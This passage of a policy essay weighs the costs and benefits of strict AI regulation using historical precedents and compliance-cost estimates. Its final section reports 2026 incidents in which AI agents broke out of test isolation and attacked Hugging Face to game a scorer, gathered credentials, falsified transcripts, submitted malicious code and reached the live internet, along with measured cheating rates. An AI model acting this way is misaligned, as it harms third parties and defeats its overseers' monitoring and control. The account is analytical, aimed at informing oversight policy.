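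Makarin and colleagues caution against taking the figure literally, and could not estimate the benefit of avoiding meltdowns. They attribute much of the slowdown to fear and lobbying. In Congress, donations from fossil fuel companies were associated with votes against nuclear power only after Chernobyl. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against it. Regulation is therefore responsible for only part of the loss. The slowdown may even have made nuclear power less safe, because utilities kept old reactors running past their planned retirement, and those reactors have more accidents.

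None of this is a reason to relax controls on bomb material. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which only large, expensive facilities can make, so governments can guard those facilities without adding much to the price of electricity. Strict control can be right even if the chance of theft is small and the rules for building reactors were too heavy, because no later reform would bring back the people killed if a stolen bomb destroyed a city. Reactor policy and weapons control do overlap, since a world with many more reactors would have more material to guard. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that skeptics of advanced reactors worry about the spread of weapons.

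The United States was slow to ease its reactor rules. In 2024, 45 years after the Three Mile Island accident, Congress called on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to license plants more efficiently. The commission has since issued a rule that makes it easier to license designs already authorized by the Energy or War Department (*NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*). In July 2026 it proposed to drop a 50-year-old requirement to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", while keeping the maximum doses (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). The commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change would remove ambiguity without lowering the standard. Part of the pressure for faster licensing came from AI data centers' demand for electricity.

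### Gene splicing

In 1973 biologists found a practical way to splice genes from one organism into another, and some worried that doing so might create a new disease. The following year a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg called for an international moratorium, as The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* recounts. In February 1975, scientists met with policymakers and journalists at Asilomar in California to decide how the research could resume. They discussed the risks of particular types of experiments and agreed on principles for each. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much of American biology, adopted many of these principles in its guidelines of June 1976. The guidelines required stronger containment for experiments that seemed riskier and prohibited a few.

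Many people wanted stricter rules. On the day the federal guidelines came out in 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated, televised meeting on whether to ban gene-splicing research, which would have stopped it at Harvard and MIT. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) describes the meeting and reports that the federal rules loosened over the following years as laboratories gained experience and the feared dangers failed to appear. The first revisions came slowly, partly because the guidelines had no clear process for changing them, but the government relaxed the rules quickly in the early 1980s. The caution probably set the research back by two or three years at most.

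The gene-splicing guidelines worked better than a ban would have because they let most experiments go ahead in contained laboratories, and those experiments produced the evidence that later justified looser rules. The government could also enforce the guidelines easily because universities depended on federal grants. But the danger turned out to be small, so the episode is weak evidence about whether the same precautions would have contained a serious one.

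### Encryption, home taping and the early internet

Governments once had strong encryption largely to themselves. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a paper on public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met communicate secretly over a line others can overhear. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* dates the public fight over encryption to 1993, when the White House introduced the Clipper Chip. The chip would strongly encrypt people's communications, but the government would have access to a spare copy of each key, an arrangement called key escrow. Consumers and manufacturers mostly ignored it. By 1996 the chip no longer mattered, and the only significant buyer of phones containing it was the Justice Department, according to the encyclopedia article *Clipper chip*.

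American law did not limit the use of encryption at home, so the Clinton administration turned to export controls. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that companies could easily export products that let officials recover the key, but had trouble exporting those that didn't. Most companies did not want to pay for separate American and foreign versions, so the administration hoped the export rules would also change what Americans bought. By about 2000 it had relaxed those rules and stopped pushing for controls at home, according to *Regulating Contested Reality* in Technology's Stories.

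The most common explanation for this failure is that encryption was too easy to copy. PGP, a program for encrypting email, was free and easy to share, and controls on American products could not take it away from anyone who already had it. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues instead that the government gave in because technology companies warned that key escrow would limit their growth abroad. The companies had an obvious interest in saying so, but their warning was credible only because foreign customers could get good encryption elsewhere, so the two explanations largely agree. The controls burdened law-abiding American sellers and did little to stop determined criminals.

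Congress made a different mistake with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which required digital audio recorders to include technology that limited copying and added a royalty to the price of recorders and blank media. The act did not cover general-purpose computers, which people soon used to copy music. An AI law could become outdated in the same way if it defined dangerous models by a compute threshold and developers found ways to build equally capable models with less compute. In the same decade the government mostly left the early internet alone, and Winter and Bullock think that decision has held up better than the 1992 act. Waiting was reasonable there because lawmakers could expect to correct most of the problems later.

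### Choosing a precedent

These cases vary enough to support almost any position on AI, so policymakers need a way to choose among them. Two useful criteria are how concentrated production is and whether a regulator can detect use, because they determine whether a rule can be enforced. Irreversible harm strengthens the argument for acting before the evidence is complete. It also matters whether lawmakers revised the rules, because revision limits the burden when a fear proves mistaken.

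| Technology | Who makes it | Can people undo the harm? | Can a regulator detect use? | Did the rules change with experience? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early road vehicles | A modest number of manufacturers | Mostly limited to single accidents | Yes, on any public road | Too late for the first cars |
| Nuclear reactors | A few large companies | Only slowly after a meltdown | Yes | Yes, but often during construction |
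| Bomb material | A few large facilities | No | Often, at the facility | Controls remain strict |
| Gene splicing | Research laboratories | Many feared not | Mostly, through grants | Yes, within about a decade |
| Encryption | Anyone who can write or copy software | Varies from crime to crime | Rarely | The government gave up |

Frontier AI resembles bomb material in some important ways. Few companies build these models, and they train them in large data centers that are hard to hide. Some of the harm could be permanent, for example if a model escaped its developer's control. Using a model is harder to detect than training one, because a company can run a finished model on its own computers without outsiders knowing, so a government would need reports or access to see it. A government could probably enforce strict rules on frontier developers, as it does on drug and aircraft makers, and could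 have good reason to adopt them before a disaster.

Unlike plutonium, a frontier model has many peaceful uses, so strict rules could impose a burden closer to that of the reactor rules. The reactor builders' experience suggests that regulators should settle the standard before a company begins an expensive training run and not change it until the model is finished. Pielke proposes requiring regulators to find a substantial hazard before they change a reactor's design during construction, and an AI law could include a similar condition. Like the gene-splicing guidelines, it could also let developers study dangerous behavior under containment, then be relaxed if the danger proves small. That would require an easier way to revise the rules than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill offers.

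Some developers release their models openly, publishing the weights so that anyone can download and run them. Before publication, such a model is as easy to regulate as the company's other models. After publication, encryption is the better precedent, because people can easily copy the weights and run them on private computers, where neither the developer nor the government can see what they do. Law-abiding users would obey a law that required them to keep the model's safety features on, but criminals would ignore it, much as they could have avoided the Clipper Chip by using PGP. A regulator who wants to prevent misuse of an open model therefore has to act before its release.

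Acting that early could work better for AI than it did for encryption. A capable programmer could write strong encryption software from published mathematics, so blocking one product only sent customers to another. Training a frontier model takes far more money and computing power, so holding back a dangerous one could keep most people from using its abilities until another developer published a similar model. Holding it back would also burden everyone who wanted to study, adapt or build on it, including researchers looking for its flaws. If training becomes much cheaper, more people will be able to build such models, and controls on release will start to fail as the encryption controls did.

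## Estimating what strict rules cost

Restricting the release of an AI model burdens everyone who would have used it, but official estimates of an AI law's cost rarely include that burden. They mostly count what companies spend to comply, and sometimes the regulator's budget, because economists can calculate both from wages, invoices and accounts. To estimate the other burdens, economists have to guess what would have happened without the rule. These burdens include delay, firms that never enter the market, benefits that users forgo, and activity that moves abroad, and they can make up the larger part of the total. Peltzman, for example, found that most of the loss from the 1962 drug law came from drugs that were never introduced.

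### Compliance spending

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, such as deciding who gets into a school. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated the cost of meeting the proposed duties in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which they wrote for the European Commission before the law was final. They assumed an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. They split each duty into tasks, used standard German government tables to estimate the hours each task would take, and added the price of outside data, services and extra staff. The total was €29,277 a year for one system, or 17% of its development cost. Making the system robust and accurate cost the most, at €10,733, followed by human oversight at €7,764.

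Companies would do some of this work without a law. Renda and colleagues estimated that existing practice and learning would cut the figure by around 36% by 2025. They also assumed that only 10% of AI systems would count as high-risk, which gave a total of €1.6–3.3 billion for the global industry in 2025. Certification would cost extra, at about €16,800–23,000 for an outside examination of one product. A company could instead set up a quality management system, a documented set of procedures for checking its own work, for €193,000–330,000 plus €71,400 a year.

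The Center for Data Innovation derived a much larger total from the same study. Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, predicted that the annual cost would reach €10.9 billion by 2025 and that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. A small business with one high-risk product would pay up to €400,000, about 40% of its profits. The center belongs to an American think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry.

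CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the original study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had probably applied the 17% to all AI spending, although the main duties cover only a small share of systems, and had ignored what companies already do. The €400,000 was probably the highest set-up cost for a quality system plus a year's maintenance, which a company pays in full only if it has no such system already. CEPS was defending its own work for the institution that proposed the law, but its main objection, that the 17% shouldn't be applied to all AI spending, is sound because the law leaves most AI alone.

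The lower total is also incomplete, because Renda and colleagues left out external legal advice and consultants and mostly ignored one-off costs such as retraining staff. Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, criticized both sides' figures.

Cost figures for the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), suggest how widely such estimates can vary. Renda and colleagues list a 2013 forecast that the law would cost the average small or medium-sized firm €3,000–7,200 a year. They also list a 2020 report in which 74% of such firms had spent more than $100,000 on privacy compliance. The second figure comes from DataGrail, which sells compliance software, and it isn't an annual cost, so the two are only loosely comparable.

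In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" to simplify the AI Act along with privacy, data and cybersecurity laws. The Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) put the saving in administrative costs at up to €5 billion by 2029. According to *What can businesses hope to gain from the EU's Digital Omnibus?*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, this includes at least €1 billion a year and a further one-off saving of €1 billion. Only part of the total comes from changes to the AI Act. eeNews Europe reported that simpler documentation for smaller companies would save €225 million a year. The Commission also estimated that digital "business wallets", which have little to do with AI, would save €150 billion a year if every company adopted one.

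The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) called the savings estimates simplistic and one-sided, because negative effects could outweigh the savings. Industry wants to go further than the Commission. Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), who runs the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, argued in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* that makers of machinery and medical devices already struggle with the cost of existing rules and that no evidence of harm justifies tight oversight of them.

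Few estimates exist of what American state AI laws cost, and opponents tend to argue from principle. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, calls for a light federal law that addresses the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. A rough estimate could start from staff time, since the state laws mostly require documents and reports. A developer that assigned 50 people to this work at $400,000 each would spend $20 million a year, and up to $60 million if California, New York and Illinois each required entirely different documents. The higher figure better supports a single national standard, though in practice much of the work for one state would serve the others.

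### One cost, two firms

A regulatory cost that is small for an industry as a whole can still be ruinous for some of its members, because part of it is fixed. The quality management system, for example, costs €264,400–401,400 in the first year, including maintenance. That would be 26–40% of annual spending for a ten-person firm that spends €1 million, but less than 0.005% for a frontier developer that spends €10 billion. The €10 billion assumption is modest, since Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, reports that five large technology companies were on course to invest more than $800 billion between them in 2026.

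| | Ten-person firm | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual spending (assumed) | €1 million | €10 billion |
| First-year cost as a share of spending | 26–40% | 0.003–0.004% |
| Later years | 7% | 0.0007% |
| First year, if the developer's system costs 100 times as much | – | 0.3–0.4% |

The last row is included because a frontier developer would need a far more elaborate system than a small firm. Even in that row, the small firm's share is 100 times as high as the frontier developer's.

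The example probably overstates the cost for many small firms. One expert whom Renda and colleagues consulted estimated the set-up cost at €80,000–160,000 for a company of 100 people. Small firms may also have simpler products, and a firm with several products can spread the cost among them. Renda and colleagues expected only a moderate effect on small firms' survival if the law covered only high-risk systems. But they warned that the one-off cost could keep new firms out of industries that had been lightly regulated.

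### Delay

The cost of a delay is its length multiplied by the cost of each day. In Europe, much of the waiting has been for technical standards, which explain in detail how companies can meet the law. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, says that a company realistically needs 6–12 months to implement one standard, and that the European standards bodies were planning about 35. A company would not need all of them and could work on several at once, but most were due only months before the legal duties were to take effect. The Commission later proposed delaying the duties until the standards were ready.

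A day's delay costs a frontier developer the extra profit that the new model would have earned over the old one. Outsiders can't observe that profit, but the cost of the hardware gives some sense of the sums involved. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt data center campus costs about $41 billion, roughly two-thirds of it for computing equipment. If that equipment lasts five years, leaving it idle for 45 days wastes about $670 million of its value. However, a testing period like the one in Senator Warner's bill would not idle the equipment, because the developer could use it to run older models or train the next one.

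### Firms and products that never appear

Products that companies decide not to make because of a rule can't be counted directly, so researchers look for a drop in the number of new products after the rule takes effect. The GDPR, which restricts the use of personal data, came into force in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google Play, the main store for Android phones, from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps entering it fell by 47.2%.

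The apps that left had a combined market share of about 3.3%, so few people missed them. The drop in new apps mattered more. Developers can't tell in advance which app will succeed, so fewer attempts meant fewer hits, and the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%. Using a model of how people choose among apps, which allowed for users switching to similar ones, Janßen and colleagues estimated that the fall in entry would eventually lower consumer surplus by 32%. That figure leaves out any gain in privacy that users did not notice. Privacy did improve somewhat, as the share of new apps asking for sensitive permissions fell from about 50% before the law to 44% afterwards.

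The study has no control group, because the law affected apps all over the world. In the year around its start, 42.1% of apps by EU developers disappeared, but so did 37.7% to 50% of apps from six countries outside the EU, including Japan and India. The law may have driven out those apps too, or something else may have caused the exits. Google was clearing outdated and low-quality apps from its store in the same period, and Apple's store did not lose a third of its apps. Janßen and colleagues reply that Google's purges over privacy came too early or too late to explain the spike in exits.

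The evidence on entry is stronger. The number of new apps fell by about half on Apple's store as well, which Google's policies can't explain, although a maturing market might explain some of the fall. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had quit altogether. The law seems to have deterred many apps, but the estimate that it caused a third to leave seems too high.

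France offers a sharper test, because its labor rules become much heavier once a company has 50 employees. The company must then set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen, 2023) found that the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below that size. It also found that when demand grew in their export markets, firms just under the threshold increased their innovation much less than other firms did, apparently to avoid growing past it.

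Aghion and colleagues estimated from these patterns that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%. This is enough to cut annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%, with a welfare loss equivalent to at least 2.2% of consumption. The harm was confined to small improvements, because a firm that was going to cross the threshold anyway had reason to aim for an invention big enough to justify the expense. But Griffith and Macartney, whom Aghion and colleagues cite, compared multinational companies' subsidiaries and found that strict job protection reduced radical innovation and left incremental innovation unchanged.

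Neither study's percentages can be assumed to hold for AI. App developers are numerous and often tiny, and the privacy law hurt their advertising income as well as raising their costs. Small companies that build cheap products on somebody else's AI model would be in a similar position if a law covered them. But the app developers' experience is a poor guide to how regulation would affect the few companies that train frontier models.

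The French result applies better to the design of thresholds. A developer might train a model with slightly less than 10^26 operations to stay outside the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, just as a French company might stop at 49 employees. But a developer competing for the best model has much more to gain from crossing the threshold than a company does from hiring a fiftieth employee. The French duties also continue as long as the company stays large, whereas a testing rule applies to each model separately.

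### Benefits forgone

The AI boom is large enough that a clumsy rule could destroy a lot of value. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Furman (2026) puts American spending on data centers and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, he estimates that the buildout has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the investment is spent on imports. Including the accompanying stock market boom brings the figure to 0.6%, or about $200 billion a year.

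That is roughly how much current output would be at stake if a rule ended the boom altogether. In Furman's model, an end to the boom and its stock gains would take about half a percentage point off growth in the first year and a quarter point in the second, "nothing resembling a recession". He presents this as one model's result rather than the final word. No serious proposal in Congress would go nearly that far, and a required wait before release would leave most of the construction in place. Some of the money would also go elsewhere, since private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers has shrunk as a share of GDP during the boom.

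These numbers measure what people spend on AI and capture little of what they get out of it. Furman excludes productivity gains, the signs of which he calls "debatable and not large". Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also found small effects so far and attributed the recent pickup in productivity to older causes. GDP also misses some benefits, such as free advice that saves someone a trip to a lawyer. Still, most of the benefits a strict rule could prevent lie in the future, so any estimate of them is a forecast about AI.

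The form of the rule then matters a great deal. Suppose AI will add 1% to the economy's output every year. A rule that holds back each new model for 45 days puts the economy 45 days behind where it would have been:

lost output in a year ≈ 1% × 45/365 ≈ 0.12%

The loss stays near that level for as long as the rule lasts. Suppose a different rule makes research harder without holding anything back, so that AI adds 0.9% a year instead. The loss starts smaller, at 0.1% in the first year, but reaches about 1% by the tenth. The 1962 drug law did mainly this second kind of damage. A fixed wait could do the same if developers needed the income or users from one model to build the next.

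### Activity abroad and public spending

If a company moves its laboratory from Paris to London, France loses jobs and tax revenue, but customers everywhere may still get the product. A national government would count most of that loss, while a global estimate would include little beyond the cost of moving. Economists can track relocations through company registrations, investment and where researchers work, but they can't easily tell which moves a rule caused. Mueller predicted a brain drain from Europe but did not estimate its size.

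Moving does not always free a company from strict rules. The GDPR applies to any firm that handles EU residents' data, wherever it is based, so a firm can avoid it only by no longer serving Europeans. Renda and colleagues thought the AI Act might similarly keep some foreign firms out of the EU, but warned against overstating the effect. European customers would be worse off if firms stayed out, and a count of relocated laboratories would not include that harm.

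Public spending is the easiest item to look up. Renda and colleagues give the budgets of several EU agencies for comparison. The chemicals agency spent about €113 million in a year, and the cybersecurity agency had a budget of about €17 million in 2019. Fees from industry can pay for part of this, but they are unreliable. The chemicals agency's registration fees fell from €78 million in 2018 to €31 million in 2019. An estimate must count each fee only once, as a cost either to the company or to the public.

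These sums are small compared with the possible losses from delays or from companies being deterred from entering the market, so a government that saves money on its regulator may raise the total burden. Before the AI Act passed, Renda and colleagues found that organizations qualified to certify AI products were in "extremely short supply", so they expected these organizations to charge high prices at first. The drug industry had a similar problem until user fees paid for more reviewers.

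### Do large companies want strict rules?

A fixed cost that barely affects a large company but severely burdens a small one gives the large company an advantage. Some critics therefore suspect that AI developers who ask for regulation want to shut out competitors. Economists use the term "regulatory capture" for an industry bending the rules or the regulator to its own advantage, as the railways tried to do with Britain's red flag law. If these critics are right, the damage from a strict AI law would be higher prices and fewer choices, and it would appear long after companies had finished the compliance paperwork.

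Supporters of frontier AI laws reply that high thresholds spare small firms. A ten-person company with €1 million to spend can't afford a training run of 10^26 operations, so the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would not apply to it, and it would not face the high percentages in the table above. Small firms do face them under laws like the AI Act, which regulate products by how they are used, whatever the size of the maker.

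The reply is convincing for the smallest firms but less so for a challenger that has just raised enough money to compete with the leaders. Such a company would be above the threshold but have less revenue than the leaders to cover the cost. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will also apply to more companies each year. And a rule that restricts the release of open models can harm small firms that it doesn't cover, because they build on those models.

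The behavior of large companies does not establish their motives. Anthropic supports mandatory testing, but other developers signed September's voluntary pledge, and trade associations in Europe lobby against the AI Act. If strict rules simply benefited the biggest firms, more of those firms would be asking for them. A legislator can judge a clause without knowing why a company supports it, by working out what it would cost the strongest likely challenger and whether a cheaper clause would provide as much safety.

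### Trust as a benefit

Rules might also bring in customers. The Commission defended the AI Act partly by arguing that people would use more AI if they trusted it. The economic argument is that buyers who can't tell a safe product from a dangerous one will hesitate to buy either, so makers of safe products will sell more if a reliable certificate lets them prove their products are safe. Carollo and colleagues report that most American firms still use AI lightly or not at all, so adoption has plenty of room to grow, although many of those firms may have no use for it yet.

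There is little direct evidence for this effect. Steamboat traffic grew after the inspection law of 1852, but it might have grown anyway. Janßen and colleagues cite two studies of the GDPR in which a company's remaining customers became valuable enough to make up for those it lost. That could reflect trust, or the customers who stayed could have been more valuable to begin with. There is better evidence that regulation can sometimes encourage innovation. Aghion and colleagues cite work by Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian, who found that job protection laws in American states increased innovation, perhaps because employees took more risks when their employer could not easily dismiss them.

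Trust also depends on whether the certificate means anything, and the steamboat certificates of 1838 meant little. A small firm would need to attract many customers to recover the cost of even a good certificate. If the ten-person firm in the example pays €400,000 in the first year and keeps half of each extra euro of sales as profit, it needs €800,000 in new sales to break even, equal to 80% of its total spending. The frontier developer pays 100 times as much but needs new sales equal to only 0.8% of its spending.

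## Estimating the risk that AI escapes oversight

Nobody can estimate the chance of permanently losing control of an AI system from past cases, because it has never happened. Under a common statistical rule, a developer that has released 100 models without a catastrophe can be 95% confident that the chance of one at the next release is below about 3%. That figure can mislead, because the rule assumes the next model will resemble the earlier ones, and frontier developers are trying to build models that differ from them.

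Safety engineers often study a rare disaster by breaking it into steps and estimating how likely each one is. For people to permanently lose control of an AI system, it would have to act against its developer's wishes, get past the safeguards, and either go unnoticed or resist being stopped. Every later attempt to regain control would also have to fail. Events in 2026 provide good evidence about misbehavior and broken safeguards, but almost none about whether people could regain control of a system much more capable than today's.

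### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could break into software. Without being told to, AI agents that the company had meant to isolate from each other found a way to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's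 automatic scorer worked, so they could get credit anyway.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) supports this explanation. None of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents were trying to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not perform, so the attack did not raise their scores. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might help the group. Theorists of AI risk have long predicted this behavior, because access is useful for almost any goal, even a harmless one.

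Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical. A few refused to take part. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board around that time joined in.

People were slow to notice. One OpenAI team had seen early signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. The agents gained control of Hugging Face servers on July 11, and Hugging Face cut them off on July 13. OpenAI's security team got its first useful alert on July 19, the day the agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. The team then began shutting down the test runs. So people had temporarily lost control, mostly because nobody at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing.

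The incident is weaker evidence about the products customers use, because OpenAI ran the tests with fewer safeguards than it applies to public models. It later found that the standard instructions and software around ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test. OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it was not running them during these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That may well be true, but OpenAI had by then studied the incident closely and improved its monitoring, so the claim is a poor guide to how well the monitors would catch a different kind of failure.

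The model behind most of the attack was for internal research and OpenAI did not intend to release it, so a rule that applied only to releases would not have covered it.

METR could investigate only what OpenAI agreed to. OpenAI set the dates, and the agreement excluded the quality of its safeguards and its response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR wrote that the report disclosed every important removal. METR took no payment beyond about $400,000 in computing credits for the analysis. It acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting decisions.

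Agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, apparently as small experiments to fool the scorer rather than people. The transcripts were also so long that the investigators used AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

### The British test and OpenAI's pause

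A second incident occurred at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before and after release. It gives them open internet access and turns off some safety filters to find out what they can do. On July 28, 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test, according to its *Incident Report*. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the institute found 19 cases of unsanctioned action by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The worst was an attack on an open-source project, to which one of the agents submitted malicious code. AISI knew of no real-world harm.

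As at OpenAI, some of the tasks had no apparent solution because the testers had set them up incorrectly. AISI had also not told the models to avoid manipulating people. According to Cyber Daily, AISI said it had previously been unclear whether models with alignment training, which teaches them to behave as their developers intend, needed such instructions. Better test design would probably have prevented some of the 19 cases. But customers also give agents impossible tasks and incomplete instructions, so the results are still relevant to ordinary use.

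In October AISI published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack on the open-source project. Its researchers replayed the scenario and found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. Yet when they asked the model separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. A regulator therefore can't rely on a model's answers to ethical questions to predict what it will do. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but wrote more often that they were in a test, so it is unclear whether they are safer or only better at recognizing tests.

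OpenAI had another failure on September 20. An agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it reached the live internet and used a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and suspended training, evaluation and most tool use for its most capable models until October 1. In its safety case, a structured argument from evidence that an activity is safe enough, the company had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The first assumption was wrong, but monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

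That is much faster than in July, and it is the best evidence from 2026 that a developer can improve its control after a failure. Less reassuringly, OpenAI's written safety argument contained an error that the company discovered only when a model exploited it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* concedes that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each more capable generation of models behaves in new and complex ways.

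OpenAI also made the decision to pause on its own. In August, Anthropic had argued that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Both companies were preparing to go public, so each had financial reasons to avoid both delays and an embarrassing accident.

Incident counts could eventually support a rough estimate of how often safeguards fail. Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three in which its models had escaped a test environment, or about one in 47,000. If every run had that chance independently, another 141,000 runs would produce at least one escape with this probability:

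1 − (1 − 1/47,000)^141,000 ≈ 95%

Even a tiny risk per run thus makes at least one failure nearly certain for a large developer. The real risk could be higher or lower, because some failures can be prevented and others are not independent. Anthropic blamed a misconfigured test environment, which it can fix, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face recruited each other.

Published counts are also a minimum. 北京商报 reports that two companies affected by the Anthropic escapes had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. But a rising count may only mean that developers are looking harder. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents along with a new process for reporting them internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

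### How often models cheat

Tests can measure misbehavior more systematically than incidents can, because every model faces the same situations. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published the rates at which 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the rate as the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

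| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and the rates for Google's models differ almost eightfold. High rates of cheating are therefore avoidable, and developers appear able to reduce them a great deal. A rule that required every developer to match the best would mostly burden those that have done less to reduce cheating.

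Measured cheating rates depend heavily on the test. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, had 22 models attempt 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited 1,518 runs individually. With ordinary instructions, the models cheated in 37.1% of the runs they passed. Explicit prohibitions and a threat of failure cut the overall tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under stricter instructions. Earlier audits of similar tests found far less cheating, in one case in 0.3% of records, partly because the auditors counted different things.

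Even a model that rarely cheats can do harm, because the damage also depends on how often people use it and what it can do when it misbehaves. At a rate of 0.8%, a million runs would include about 8,000 with cheating. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate in the table, but OpenAI treats its Astra models as possibly having critical hacking abilities, so a rare failure could be more serious than a common one in a weaker model. Gray Swan classes cheating as a "loss of control" risk. That label is reasonable for a warning sign, but an agent deleting the wrong file is far less serious than an agent that nobody can switch off.

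### What outsiders can see

Public authorities will find it harder to keep track of developers if AI research accelerates. This could happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026 and based partly on the company's internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI's help with research. At twice the earlier pace, AI would progress as much in the two years a bill might take to pass as it previously would have in four. But well-specified tasks are the easiest to measure, and progress on them may exaggerate progress on research that requires judgment about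 what to try.

Outsiders can't fully check the estimate. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative from the published version, saying it could help other developers speed up. Publishing it might indeed have made the race more dangerous, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping its methods secret. The public and most legislators must trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see, and METR saw it only because Anthropic agreed. METR also concluded that Anthropic's own risk report in August had understated the acceleration, so the company's statements alone would have given officials a less accurate picture.

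This is strong evidence about oversight by public authorities, and it doesn't depend on any prediction about dangerous AI. OpenAI has since begun hosting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access to the company. But a company can limit voluntary access, however generous. A government could see the withheld evidence without publishing it if it had a legal right to inspect and could keep the material secure.

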